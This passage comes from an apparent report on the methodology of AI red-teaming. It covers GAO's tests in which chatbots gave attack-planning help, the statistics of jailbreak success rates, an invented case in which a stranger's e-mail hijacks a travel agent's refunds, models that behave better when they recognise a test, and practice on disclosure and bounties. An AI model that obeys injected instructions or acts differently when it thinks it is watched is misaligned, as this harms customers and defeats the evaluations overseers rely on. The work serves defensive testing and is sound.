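Anthropic objected that nobody could use the results to compare the chatbots, because GAO had given them different scenarios. GAO agreed, and also accepted that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and had tested the chatbots at only one point in time.

Anthropic's other main objection was that GAO hadn't compared the chatbots with planning done without AI, and so hadn't measured uplift. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its work, according to IBTimes UK. Yet GAO also made a claim about uplift when it wrote that AI had taken hours to generate plans that "could have taken weeks or months". The claim may be true, but the test doesn't support it, because nobody tried to write the same plans with a search engine. GAO says that many of the details were already on the internet.

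It is also unclear how much of each plan came from the chatbot. The investigators put the plans together from the chatbots' replies, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the report didn't always separate these contributions. GAO replied that it had described its methods and that ChatGPT had still provided information someone could use in an attack.

The companies also said they had improved their products since the spring. The tested versions were Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Homeland Security News Wire. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the prompts behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses, and the new model generally refused more of them or gave safer answers. It also refused the prompts behind three responses that OpenAI admitted had fallen short of its policies, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable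 terror plans in test* (2026).

This replay is weak evidence that the problem was fixed. OpenAI ran it without independent verification, using requests the investigators had written to get past an older model. When ChatGPT refused, the investigators tried something else, and a real attacker would do the same with GPT-6 Astra.

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, objected that GAO had used paid American accounts. The company considers these less risky than free or foreign ones and moderates them differently, so the result may not apply to other accounts. But a person planning an attack in the United States could presumably pay for an account too.

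### GAO's answer, and what the test supports

In the video interview that FedScoop describes, Walsh recalled a discussion with one of the companies about more than 300 prompts. The company said about a third of them got harmless answers, a third were refused, and a third got replies that steered the user towards something less harmful. Walsh was unimpressed and said, "We got the nefarious information that we were after".

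He is right that the safeguards failed. A chatbot that refuses a hundred times and then provides the plan hasn't stopped the attacker. The disagreement is partly about what to count. OpenAI's three bad responses out of 325 are less than 1%, but GAO wanted one plan from ChatGPT and got it. A low percentage of bad responses is little protection against an attacker who can keep asking.

| Conclusion | Does the test support it? | Reason |
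|---|---|---|
| In spring 2026, determined investigators could get help with planning an attack from all four chatbots | Yes | They got it, and experts checked much of it |
| One chatbot was safer than another | No | Each had one test, and the scenarios differed |
| Most such attempts succeed | No | GAO ran one test per chatbot |
| A beginner would succeed within 12 hours | No | The investigators added their own experience and research |
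| AI saves an attacker weeks of work | No | There was no comparison without AI |
| The newest versions have the same weakness | No | Somebody would have to attack them afresh |

One success is weak evidence of how often a chatbot would give up a plan. The usual statistical standard rules out only success rates that would give the observed result less than a 5% chance of occurring, so GAO's result for each chatbot is consistent with any rate from about 5% to 100%.

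A stronger study would have several teams attempt each scenario, with a comparison group that had no AI, as in an uplift test. CSET suggests that tests of safeguards could always include an unguarded version of the model, which would show how much help the safeguards remove. Anthropic asked GAO for enough detail to reproduce the results, according to Scripps News. GAO has a good reason to keep its prompts from the public, but that reason doesn't apply to the developers who would have to fix the problem.

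### A lucky attack can look like a good one

Testers who find a bad output should first try to reproduce it. Suppose the travel company's testers send each of 40 malicious e-mails to the agent 10 times, and the most successful one gets the agent to redirect a refund twice. This result doesn't establish that the attack works 20% of the time.

But suppose all 40 e-mails are equally good and each works 2% of the time. The chance that at least one of them succeeds twice or more is about 48%, so the e-mail that looks best may have succeeded by chance. The testers picked it because of its good result, so they can't use the same result to estimate how well it works. They should test that e-mail again, perhaps 100 times, and report only the new runs.

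If the e-mail succeeds in 2 of the next 100 runs, the company still has a weakness, but it differs from the one its testers thought they had found.

### What persistence adds

Let *p* be the probability that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and if the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

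1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a success rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A developer could accurately report that the agent resists 98% of attacks even though an attacker who can try 50 times usually succeeds at least once.

This calculation assumes that every prompt has the same 2% chance of success. Suppose instead that half the prompts never work and the other half work 4% of the time. The average is still 2%, but an attacker who picks one prompt at random and repeats it 50 times has a 50% chance of picking one that never works. The other prompts succeed at least once in 50 attempts about 87% of the time, so the attacker's overall chance of success is about 44%.

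| How the prompts differ | Average success rate for one attempt | Chance of success when the attacker repeats one randomly chosen prompt 50 times |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt works 2% of the time | 2% | 64% |
| Half work 4% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 44% |
| One in ten works 20% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 10% |
| One in 50 always works, the rest never | 2% | 2% |

In the last row, repeating the same prompt doesn't improve an attacker's chance of success, but trying different prompts does. An attacker who picks a new prompt at random for every attempt has a 64% chance of success in all four cases. The limited benefit of repeating a prompt may explain why repeated attacks in the US government's agent-hijacking tests raised the success rate less than independent attempts would have.

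The company needs to know which row applies because the repairs differ. If one e-mail always works, testers can study it to find out why. When every e-mail works occasionally, the company may do better to limit how many an outsider can send before someone investigates. Testers should therefore report each prompt's success rate along with the average.

Attempts are often not independent. An earlier refusal in a conversation may make another more likely, or the attacker may learn from it and do better. The formula also leaves out account bans.

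### What 300 failures to break the system prove

Now suppose the attack never works in 300 attempts. Its true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failed attempts in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and a higher rate would make such a run less likely. The *95% upper bound* on the success rate is therefore about 1%. When every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this bound, so 3,000 failed attempts give an upper bound of about 0.1%.

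Even a 1% failure rate may be too high for a common action. If the travel agent handles 100,000 bookings a month, it could complete 300 test bookings without an error and still get nearly 1,000 wrong every month.

The calculation also requires the 300 trials to be independent and drawn at random from the situations the company cares about. If the testers send 30 different e-mails 10 times each, and each e-mail either always works or never does, the nine repetitions of each e-mail add no information and the upper bound is about 10%.

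Red-team attempts are also not a random sample of use. Testers choose attempts that they expect to cause trouble, and change the ones that don't. If 5% of attempts succeed, the share of ordinary customers who have a problem will therefore often be much lower. But it could be higher in situations the testers never thought of. If nobody on the team has tried to book for a passenger with only one name, 300 clean results give no information about those passengers.

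The attempts also aren't a random sample of real attacks. Criminals may be more skilled than the testers, have more time, or know newer techniques. The 300 failed attempts therefore support only a narrower claim, that fewer than 1% of similar attacks by similar testers would succeed on the version tested.

For failures that nobody provokes, the company can get closer to a random sample by selecting past requests at random, removing personal details and replaying them in a test environment. It can't do this for attacks, because it has no list of everything an attacker might try.

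### When most of the alarms are false

So far I have assumed that testers always know whether an attempt succeeded.

 In a large test, a model usually makes that decision, and it makes mistakes.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harmful ones but also flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful outputs | Harmless outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
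| Judge flags it | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Judge doesn't flag it | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are correct. The judge seems accurate, but harmless outputs are so common that a small error rate produces more false alarms than there are harmful outputs. A team that counted every flag as a harmful output would report a harm rate of 5.85%, almost six times the true figure.

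If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the total by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share of outputs flagged, then dividing by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate: (5.85% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 1%. But the result is very sensitive to the error rates. If the judge actually flags 5.5% of harmless outputs rather than 5%, the same 585 flags imply that only about 0.4% of outputs are harmful.

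Having people read the flagged outputs is safer. It removes the 495 false alarms but doesn't find the 10 harmful outputs that the judge missed. The team should also check a random sample of the 9,415 unflagged outputs, though a sample of 500 would more likely than not contain none of those 10.

The more times testers try a request, the more likely they are to get a false alarm. Suppose they try each forbidden request 50 times on a system that never produces anything harmful, and count the request as a successful attack if the judge flags any reply. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of replies and its errors are independent, they would count about 92% of the requests as successful attacks.

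### When two success rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing attack success rates often doesn't show which system is safer. A buyer who sees rates of 40% for one system and 65% for another will probably choose the first. They argue that the comparison supports that choice only if the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each measures its quantity accurately.

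They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% on the old drug survive for three, nobody would conclude from those figures that the new drug is better. Red-teamers make the same mistake when they compare the result of one attempt with the best result of many.

Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method succeeded 89% of the time against a version of Meta's Llama 2, compared with 31% for a rival method. Their method changed the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. It generated 392 responses to each harmful request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge, while the rival method got one response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the gap may come largely from the number of attempts.

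Chouldechova and colleagues tested this explanation on two versions of Llama 2, with the same 100 requests and 49 responses at each of 49 settings. The average success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. The chance of at least one success in 49 rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it gave many hopeless ones a small chance, and repeated attempts made at least one success more likely.

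They also sent each of 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to one Llama 2 model 50 times, with its output set to be very random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison by Chu and colleagues had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone proposing a sophisticated attack that gets 50 tries should show that it works better than sending the plain request 50 times.

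These models are old, so the success rates don't show how current models would perform. Unequal attempts are still a problem, which testers can avoid by giving each method the same number of tries.

The second condition, accurate measurement, can fail when the requests used to test a model aren't harmful. Many of the 160 requests in Chu and colleagues' collection weren't harmful, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering the 10 requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be acceptable in two. A model that answered all 10 would look unsafe on this measure, though it might only be helpful.

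Measurement can also fail because the judge errs differently on two systems. In an example from the paper, attacks succeed half the time against both system A and system B, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's outputs. Yet it reports a success rate of 46% for A and 60% for B.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Successful attacks that the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
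| Failed attacks that the judge counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

This can happen in real tests. Researchers found that two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful answer, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Jailbreaks can also differ in how often they fool the judge. Those that add gibberish may lead a model to give a confused answer that looks harmful but is useless. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack method.

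CSET also suggests comparing versions of a model by how much testers have to alter a prompt before it gets past the safeguards. This could reveal progress that doesn't show up in the success rate, since both versions may eventually fail. But the number of altered characters is a crude measure of effort, because an expert may need a week to find one effective word, while a program can add a page of nonsense in a second.

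A single bad output still has some value. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red-teaming can reveal unexpected problems without measuring anything. The problems start when someone turns a collection of these discoveries into a percentage and uses it to rank systems.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test with a few thousand prompts will probably miss a failure that happens once in a million requests, but a popular chatbot may produce it every day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict such failures from a small test in which none occurred.

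Their method relies on the fact that a prompt the model usually refuses may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. Testers can estimate it by sending the prompt many times, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. A prompt with a 1% chance and one with a 0.001% chance will both usually get refusals, but the first is 1,000 times more likely to get a harmful answer.

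The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every prompt in the test.
2. Convert each one into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer prompts.

The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. For many kinds of data, the extremes follow a predictable pattern even when the rest of the data doesn't. In the following invented example of a 1,000-prompt test, the score rises by 0.4 each time prompts become ten times rarer.

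| Prompt | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | −1.9 | 0.12% | Test |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Test |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | −1.1 | 5% | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | −0.7 | 13% | Forecast |

The testers may have seen no harmful answers, but the forecast is that 100,000 users' prompts will probably include one that gets a harmful answer about 13% of the time.

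Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts, then checked the forecasts against samples of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the most effective prompt was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, the figure was 86%.

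That is useful for a developer deciding whether a failure is likely to appear at all, but the errors could be large. Across all settings, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are worse than overestimates because they could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

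Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

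The method also worked when nobody was attacking the model. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of developer instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about actions like seeking power or avoiding being shut down. They forecast the highest probability of a bad choice with an average error of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But a model's multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what it does with real tools.

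Jones and colleagues also calculate the chance that at least one of many prompts gets a harmful answer, using the repeated-attempt formula with a different *p* for each prompt. If a million people each send a prompt that has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

All these forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts in real use, and that attackers don't adapt. The second assumption fails whenever somebody shares a successful jailbreak, because the prompts people send then no longer resemble the ones in the test, and the extended line no longer applies to them. The forecasts also depend heavily on the ten highest scores, so another random sample of prompts could produce a different forecast.

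The researchers never checked a forecast at the scale of a popular chatbot. They believe that forecasting for billions of prompts would take only slightly more extrapolation on their graph. That seems optimistic, because going from 100,000 prompts to a billion extends the line across four more powers of ten, and a small error in its slope makes the forecast less accurate with each one.

For the travel company, the method is most promising for unprovoked failures, because the company can draw test requests from its customers' past requests. If the company can't see the rented model's word probabilities, it will have to run each request many times. It can save money by running every request a few times first and then concentrating on those that have failed at least once.

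### When the model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that the system behaves in the test as it would in use. A model may detect that a situation is artificial and behave better because of it, so a clean result may not show how it would behave in use.

Suppose the travel agent misuses a customer's card in 4% of the runs that it takes to be real, and never in runs that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the testers will measure a rate of 0.8%, a fifth of the true one. They also have about a 9% chance of seeing no misuse in 300 runs. More runs of the same kind will make the 0.8% estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 4%.

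If the testers could tell which runs the agent had recognised as tests, they could exclude them. Excluding 240 of the 300 clean runs would leave 60, giving an upper bound of about 5% instead of 1%. In practice they can't be sure. They can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic's 2025 tests with simulated users and Kissane and colleagues' 2026 audits suggest that tests contain many signs of artificiality that a model could notice. Both measured how artificial the tests look, but not how often a model recognises them or changes its behaviour as a result.

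Testers can check directly whether obvious signs of a test affect an agent's behaviour by running the same task with and without them. The travel company could use a hotel called "Test Hotel 1" and a card number of repeated digits in half its runs, and realistic details in the other half. If the agent misbehaves less often when the details are obviously fake, the company knows that its earlier results were too favourable. If there is no difference, it learns only that those particular signs don't matter.

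A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested, as agents did in one of Gray Swan's competitions when attackers told them they were in a simulation. A failure in an obviously artificial test may therefore make real use seem more dangerous than it is, so testers should try to reproduce the failure in a realistic setting before they report how often it happens.

### A checklist for a finding

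The example describes an invented finding from the travel company's refund test.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened, on which version | The agent sent a refund to a stranger's account; March version, all filters on |
| Who could cause it | Anyone who knows the customer's e-mail address |
| How often, in new runs | 31 of 100, after the e-mail had first worked in 6 of 10 |
| What else the testers tried | 39 other e-mails, 10 times each; 37 never worked |
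| How they judged success | From the payment record, which a person checked in all 100 runs |
| What they compared it with | A genuine refund notice, which the agent handled correctly in 98 of 100 runs |
| Signs that the agent recognised the test | None in its written reasoning; similar results with realistic and obviously fake details |
| Likely consequence | Loss of up to £300 per refund, which the customer may not notice for weeks |
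| Who has reproduced it | An engineer outside the red team, using only the written instructions |

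## Repairing, retesting and reporting

In 31 of 100 new runs of the refund test, a stranger's e-mail caused the travel agent to send a customer's refund to the stranger's account. The company now has to decide how urgent the problem is, who will repair it, and whether the agent should keep issuing refunds in the meantime.

### Ranking the finding and naming its owner

A finding's rank depends on its severity (how much harm one occurrence does) and its reach (how many people it could happen to). One redirected refund costs a customer up to £300, which is serious but rarely ruinous. This finding is urgent because of its reach. If 20,000 customers hold refundable bookings and a scammer has their addresses, one round of e-mails would redirect about 6,200 refunds, worth up to £1.86 million.

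The company can estimate the reach of an unprovoked failure from how often it happens in use. This doesn't work for an attack, because the attacker decides how often to try. The agent may never have received an e-mail carrying the attack, but 20,000 could arrive tomorrow.

The finding also needs one named owner with authority over whatever has to change. The head of payments is probably a better choice than the engineers who work on the model. Although the model was fooled, the rules about where refunds can go are in the booking system. She needs a deadline, and somebody senior must be told if she misses it.

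On the first day, she can lower the agent's refund limit from £300 to zero, so that an employee approves every refund until the repair is ready. She can also search the payment records for refunds that went to an account other than the one that paid. If she finds any, somebody may have found the attack before the testers did, and the company owes the affected customers an explanation and their money.

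### Choosing a repair

| Repair | What it can prevent | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training | Some injected instructions of every kind, including ones that have nothing to do with refunds | Attacks unlike the training examples | Weeks of work, then a rerun of earlier tests, because training can change other behaviour |
| A filter | E-mails that resemble known attacks | E-mails that look like ordinary business messages | It blocks some genuine e-mail |
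| Narrower permissions | Refunds to any account except the card that paid | Harm the agent can still do within its permissions | Customers whose card has closed need an employee's help |
| A changed product | Refunds that the customer hasn't confirmed on a separate screen | Customers who confirm without reading | An extra step for everyone |
| No release | All harm from the feature, for as long as it is off | Harm from the agent's other features | Customers wait for staff, and the company loses the savings it built the feature for |

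The travel company rents its model, so it may have to send the finding to the developer and leave any further training to them. The company can also withhold only the refund feature and release everything else.

### One finding, three retests

The company tries two filters, then a rule that refunds can go only to the card used to pay, then the same rule with a confirmation screen. To test each repair, it sends the original e-mail another 100 times. Testers who know how the repair works then write 40 new e-mails to get around it and send each one 10 times. Finally, the company runs 200 legitimate cases, including refund requests from customers and notices of real cancellations from airlines.

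Before the retest, it sets three conditions for turning refunds back on: no refund may go to a stranger, the new e-mails may cause at most two unwanted refunds to the customer, and the agent must handle at least 180 of the 200 legitimate cases correctly. All the results are invented.

| Version | Original e-mail: refund to a stranger (of 100) | New e-mails: refund to a stranger (of 400) | New e-mails: unwanted refund to the customer (of 400) | Legitimate cases handled correctly (of 200) |
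|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 31 | 88 | 6 | 194 |
| First filter | 0 | 71 | 5 | 193 |
| Stricter filter | 0 | 9 | 1 | 151 |
| Refunds only to the card that paid | 0 | 0 | 79 | 188 |
| The same rule, plus a confirmation screen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 186 |

The first filter stops the original e-mail every time, but the new e-mails work almost as well as they did without the filter, because it has mostly learned to recognise one message. A company that tested only the original e-mail would wrongly close the finding.

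The stricter filter also stops most of the new e-mails, but it blocks 43 legitimate e-mails. Many of these are cancellation notices, so some customers would go to the airport without knowing that their flight had been cancelled.

The card rule stops the theft, but the agent still follows the stranger's instructions. It cancels the customer's trip and refunds the money to her own card. A thief gains nothing from this, but a former partner could use it to ruin her holiday. Testers who counted only refunds to strangers would have missed this problem and reported that the repair had fully worked.

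The confirmation screen meets all three conditions, but the simulated customers in this test never confirm a refund they didn't ask for, and real people sometimes will. The company should try the screen on volunteers before relying on the test's result of zero.

Some zeros in the table are also stronger evidence than others. If no attack gets past a filter in 100 runs, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. The booking system enforces the card rule, so an engineer can read its code and confirm that it rejects every other account, however the model behaves.

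None of this has stopped the agent from following instructions in a stranger's e-mail. The same trick might get it to pay for a room in a fake hotel, so the company should open a second finding about bookings. It should also keep the 40 new e-mails and the 200 legitimate cases and rerun them whenever the developer updates the model.

Someone other than the manager whose bonus depends on the launch date should then decide whether to turn refunds back on, and should record which risks the company has accepted. If nobody had set the conditions beforehand, it would have been easy to call the stricter filter's nine failures in 400 good enough.

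### Why findings go unrepaired

The travel company's managers want to know about the problem, but many of the 17 people in China whom Ren and colleagues interviewed had worked for companies that were less willing to hear about problems. The interviewees included staff testers, contractors, university researchers and a product manager.

Interviewees commonly complained that red-teaming started too late, often only after developers had built the software (11 interviewees) and sometimes just before release (4). By then a flaw in the basic design is expensive to repair, and whoever reports it is holding up the launch. One contractor recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of testing, that they should let the defenders (the "blue team") win to save trouble later.

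Another contractor tested weather-prediction software. His team got into the system behind it and found that they could pause the sensors. Managers at first liked the fake disaster reports the testers produced and considered using them for publicity on social media. Once the managers understood the implications, they ordered the testers to stop the attacks. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defending team could not repair it.

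The testers also had little authority. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Interns are badly placed to insist that a senior engineer redesign something, even if their report is excellent.

Some organisations looked only for what a regulator would punish. One tester of a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online shop said that her company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry because it expected regulators to go after the worst. A company with that aim has no reason to fix flaws that the rules don't cover.

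These are mostly the testers' own accounts, and their managers might describe events differently. Seventeen interviews also can't show how common such pressure is, in China or anywhere else. But the incentives aren't limited to one country, and OpenAI's release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update shows that a much larger company can also put favourable usage figures ahead of testers' doubts. Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development. At the travel company, somebody could have asked where refunds are allowed to go while the refund tool was still being designed, and the card rule would have taken an afternoon to add.

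### Can a team the developer pays be independent?

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies shouldn't be the judges of their own systems' safety. Developers cite internal red-teaming when they advertise their systems as safe, but outsiders can't check the results unless the companies release evaluations that others can reproduce.

Hiring outside testers helps only partly if the company still controls them. OpenAI vets the members of its outside red-teaming network, commissions each piece of work and decides who gets it, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. A tester who hopes to be invited back has a reason to please the company. Klyman and colleagues similarly complain that companies usually choose which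 researchers get special access to their systems, and may choose their favourites.

Paid teams often get access that no volunteer would, such as a model without its safeguards, and they can talk to the engineers who will make the repair. But one person interviewed by Ren and colleagues said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to attack it in ways the defenders expect.

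Who chooses the testers, who sets the scope, and who can publish the result matter more to independence than who pays. Payment alone seems a poor test, since companies also pay the accountants who audit them. As an example of control over scope, OpenAI set the scope of the outside review of the Hugging Face attack, and that scope left out the earlier warnings. The travel company could give its hired security specialist a fixed fee, a say in the scope, and a contractual right to publish a summary after 90 days, even if the company dislikes it.

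### What to publish and what to hold back

Feffer and colleagues found no standard for disclosing red-team results. In one of their six cases, Anthropic released all the attacks its crowdworkers had written so that others could use them to test their own models. In another, it kept the details of its national-security work private because it considered them too sensitive. Organisations usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers, but not what they spent on experts.

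Both of Anthropic's decisions are defensible because the material differed. A working prompt for a dangerous weapon helps an attacker far more than it helps a reader who wants to judge the test. The number of attempts, the share that succeeded and the testers' level of access are very useful to that reader but of little use to an attacker, so a company that withholds such prompts has no excuse for withholding these details.

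The travel company could publish a notice after the repair, explaining that a stranger's e-mail could redirect refunds in the March version, that the attack worked in 31 of 100 runs, what the company changed, and whether any customer lost money. The company would leave out the e-mail's wording, because agents at other companies may run on the same model and still be vulnerable. It should send the full text and the 40 new versions privately to the model's developer.

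### How outsiders report a flaw

An outsider who finds such a flaw may not know whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and public incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports. The form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53 fields, while OpenAI's security form had seven.

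The forms often omitted what developers most needed to know. A developer can't easily reproduce a problem in "Claude" without knowing which version it was and whether the person used the website, the programming interface or another company's product. Only two reporting systems asked whether the reporter had made the flaw public or was about to, which determines how quickly the developer must act. More fields aren't always better, though, because a long form discourages people from reporting.

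The other problem is that a report tends to reach only the company it was sent to. Some attacks work on several companies' models, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers tell their competitors about them, so the finder has to. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks people who find a vulnerability in several AI services to send each organisation a separate report.

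In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and others called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and a shared channel for alerting every developer affected. FLARE-AI is a working attempt at the standard reports and the shared channel. It starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone malicious could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If the answer to the last question is yes, FLARE-AI directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime.

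The answers to the other two determine which questions follow. Six fields are required, and a thorough reporter can fill in up to 30. The software then produces a machine-readable report, which the reporter can download or send to any of several dozen developers, agencies and databases at once.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and had security researchers try early versions of FLARE-AI on real flaws they had found. They haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. They acknowledge that collecting unrepaired flaws in one place would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI stores no reports centrally, though each extra recipient is another place a report could leak from.

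### Bounties, and a threshold of 50%

Some developers pay outsiders to report flaws through a *bug bounty*. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened one for safety problems. It covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent and make it do something harmful or leak private information. To qualify, an attack must work at least 50% of the time.

If someone reported a flaw like the travel company's in an OpenAI agent, its 31% success rate would fall below the 50% threshold. A threshold keeps staff from investigating flukes, but 50% is strangely high for an attack that costs almost nothing to repeat. Requiring, say, 20 successes in 100 documented runs would exclude flukes just as well.

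The programme doesn't cover jailbreaks, for which OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns. People accepted for its biology bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions, and it shows the questions only to the participants it accepts. Keeping the questions secret is sensible, but requiring participants to stay silent about the results is harder to justify once the developer has repaired the flaw.

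### Legal protection for testers

People who test an AI system uninvited may break its terms of service, lose their accounts, or be sued under anti-hacking laws. Klyman and colleagues propose two kinds of *safe harbor*, a promise of protection for people who follow agreed rules. In a legal safe harbor, the company promises not to sue, and in a technical one, it keeps vetted researchers' accounts open even when their tests look like abuse.

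Criminals might claim to be researchers to get this protection. Klyman and colleagues answer that it would cover only people who obey the law and the company's disclosure rules, and that courts could examine their conduct afterwards. This works better for protecting researchers from lawsuits than from losing their accounts, since a company can't wait for a court before it stops someone who may be planning an attack. For accounts, they suggest that outside reviewers help vet researchers in advance.

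None of the seven developers examined when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current offered researchers comprehensive protection. Protection has since improved, but unevenly. As of November 2025, OpenAI's bounty rules promise safe harbor for "model issues research" that follows the policy, even though they offer no reward for jailbreaks. Researchers must keep security vulnerabilities confidential until the company authorizes disclosure, which it aims to do within 90 days.

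In its bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic promises not to sue people who look for vulnerabilities in good faith, but the company alone decides who qualifies. The policy puts jailbreaks out of scope but gives an e-mail address for reporting them, so it is unclear whether someone who jailbreaks Claude uninvited and reports it would have any protection.

In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others, launched a standard promise to researchers that any client can adopt. A company that adopts the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* exempts good-faith research from terms of service that would restrict it, agrees not to take legal action, and, if somebody else sues the researcher, makes known that the work was in good faith. The statement contains no explicit promise to keep the researcher's account open.

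HackerOne also advises companies not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not to withdraw the protection afterwards. Adopting the AI statement is optional, however. Anthropic runs its bounty through HackerOne but reserves the right, in its own policy, to decide by itself whether research was in good faith.

The travel company could adopt it and still leave researchers exposed, because a company can authorise tests only of systems it owns or controls. Anyone who tests the travel agent by sending it a malicious e-mail is also testing the developer's model. The travel company should get the developer's agreement first and tell researchers what the agreement covers.

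### What the law requires

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk, to carry out adversarial testing and document it. The requirement applies to the model's provider, so it wouldn't normally cover a travel company that only rents the model.

A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the duty applies either way. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as testing internally, except in some cases, such as when they have searched and found nobody suitable. The Act has separate rules on reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems. These include systems used for recruitment, but probably don't include systems that book flights.

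Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It provides for internal controls and an outside auditor, but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

Standards may eventually make such commitments easier to check. Longpre and colleagues report that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) are working on standards for reporting AI flaws.

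### Reading a system card with a question bank

Until then, readers can ask their own questions. Feffer and colleagues group theirs by stage of the test. Before the test, they ask about the version being tested, its safeguards, the threat model and how much risk is acceptable. For the test itself, they ask who took part, what incentives they had, and whether their resources matched a real attacker's. Afterwards, they ask what the test cost, who can see the results, and who is responsible for repairs.

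Here are five of those questions, put to the prompt-injection results in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.

| Question | What the results answer | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Which version, with which safeguards? | Opus 5 with extended reasoning; the coding, browsing and computer-use tests ran both with and without extra safeguards | How the safeguards would do against the Gray Swan attacks |
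| What is the threat model? | An outsider who plants instructions in material the agent reads | How much each success would cost a user, which a success rate can't show |
| Who were the attackers? | An automated attacker, and people whose competition attacks Anthropic reused | How people would do if they attacked Opus 5 directly |
| Did their resources match a real attacker's? | They had up to 200 attempts per scenario | What an automated attacker could do after practising on Opus 5, since the one in the coding test had practised on older models |
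| How well do the mitigations work? | In the browser, they cut the scenarios with a successful attack from 11 of 129 to none | Whether they would hold against someone who had studied them |

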